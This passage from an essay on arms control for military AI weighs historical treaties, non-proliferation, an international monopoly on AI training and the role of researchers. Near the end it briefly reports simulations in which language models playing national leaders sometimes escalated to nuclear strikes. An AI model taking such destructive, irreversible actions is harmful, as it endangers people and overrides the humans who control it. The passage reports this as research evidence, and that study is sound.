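Lamberth and Scharre think military AI most closely resembles the industrial weapons of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control, and they often guessed wrong about how weapons would develop. An early ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915, which used canisters, was technically legal. A 1907 rule protected only "undefended" cities from bombing, because its drafters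 did not foresee how weak air defences would be.

Early rules on a weapon have sometimes worked, partly because armies did not yet depend on it. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban defines the weapon by its purpose, sets no limit on its power, and has held so far. An AI agreement could likewise forbid a particular use, such as letting a model decide to launch nuclear weapons, and better algorithms would not make that rule obsolete. But a rival could not see whether a country was following it. Negotiators could instead regulate computing, which is easier to check, but they would have to revise those rules constantly as algorithms improve.

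### Non-proliferation or an international monopoly

Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that only one multilateral way of governing a powerful military technology has a strong precedent. In this approach, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few countries keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and compensate others for going without. The approach requires less intrusive inspection of the great powers, and cheating by others matters less because a tenth nuclear power changes the balance far less than the first did. Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 might have them within a decade.

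Arms-control history seems to offer no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful weapon that had no substitute. For example, the great powers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, and the missile defences they limited did not work well. The 1922 naval treaty is a partial exception because it covered battleships, but it did not restrict research.

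AI Frontiers argues that the non-proliferation model fails for AI even apart from the chips. AI has so many civilian uses that denying it to other countries would harm them much more than denying them nuclear technology. Its strategic value also rises gradually, whereas even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. This last point looks weaker than it did in June 2025, because by July 2026 the leading American models could complete full exploits, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could not. A country that leads by some months can therefore have a dangerous ability that its rival lacks entirely.

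AI Frontiers favors building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a widely available technology. Such standards suit ordinary product safety, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that they protect much less when a country can gain military power by cutting corners.

Wan and colleagues suggest a coalition like the one that banned cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of states agreed on a goal, set a two-year deadline, allowed majority votes and invited campaign groups to take part. The treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed it. A similar treaty might create a norm against some autonomous weapons, but it would not restrain the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI.

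Non-proliferation would also leave those two countries free to race. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their warheads because extra ones added little once each side could survive an attack and retaliate. If every improvement in AI remains worth taking a serious risk for, Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect that non-proliferation would not be enough. They therefore reconsider an international monopoly, the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. A single body would control an essential input, such as advanced chips, and lead the most advanced AI work. Inspectors would look for forbidden concentrations of chips without having to judge the purpose of every training run.

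If an international body had a monopoly on large AI training runs, the major powers might each hold a cryptographic key, with every key needed to start a run. The body could also put its data centres where any of those powers could destroy them. But whoever gained control of the body would have enormous power, and poorer countries would have reason to distrust it. It would also have to control ever smaller clusters as algorithms improved. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose between a monopoly and the alternatives. A monopoly would reduce the need for verification, but the United States would have to give up its lead, which seems harder to negotiate than inspection.

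### Whether AI researchers should lead

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms-control research. They cite simulations in which language models played national leaders and sometimes escalated to nuclear strikes. Diplomats have little experience with such failures, and researchers would have to build the tools to detect them.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that experts are missing from military AI regulation. Defence officials led the first efforts to regulate military AI, with little scientific advice. One influential definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, so it excludes most weapons in use. Critics say a US definition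 is so broad that it could include naval mines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for weapons that need machine learning to function, if the machine learning contributes to decisions about lethal force.

Scientists have a good record as technical advisers on arms control. They designed the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, and physicists such as Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin exposed the weaknesses of American missile defence. Scientists have done less well as negotiators. In the test-ban talks of the 1950s, every scientist's technical position matched his nationality. The researchers at Asilomar in 1975 succeeded partly because they ran the experiments themselves and agreed on the danger. Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that when AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference in 2017, they produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risk. Many leading AI researchers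 work for the companies that an agreement would restrict, whereas Bethe and Garwin did not depend on missile-defence contractors for their jobs.

AI researchers should therefore lead on definitions, instruments and tests, and leave the bargaining to people who answer to governments. In 1963, no seismologist could have worked out whether three or seven inspections a year were enough, because the answer depended on how much risk of cheating each government would accept. Daley recommends starting with joint technical tests and cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Researchers could begin similar tests of AI monitoring before any talks start, but they would need much shorter cycles and would have to revise their methods as the models changed.
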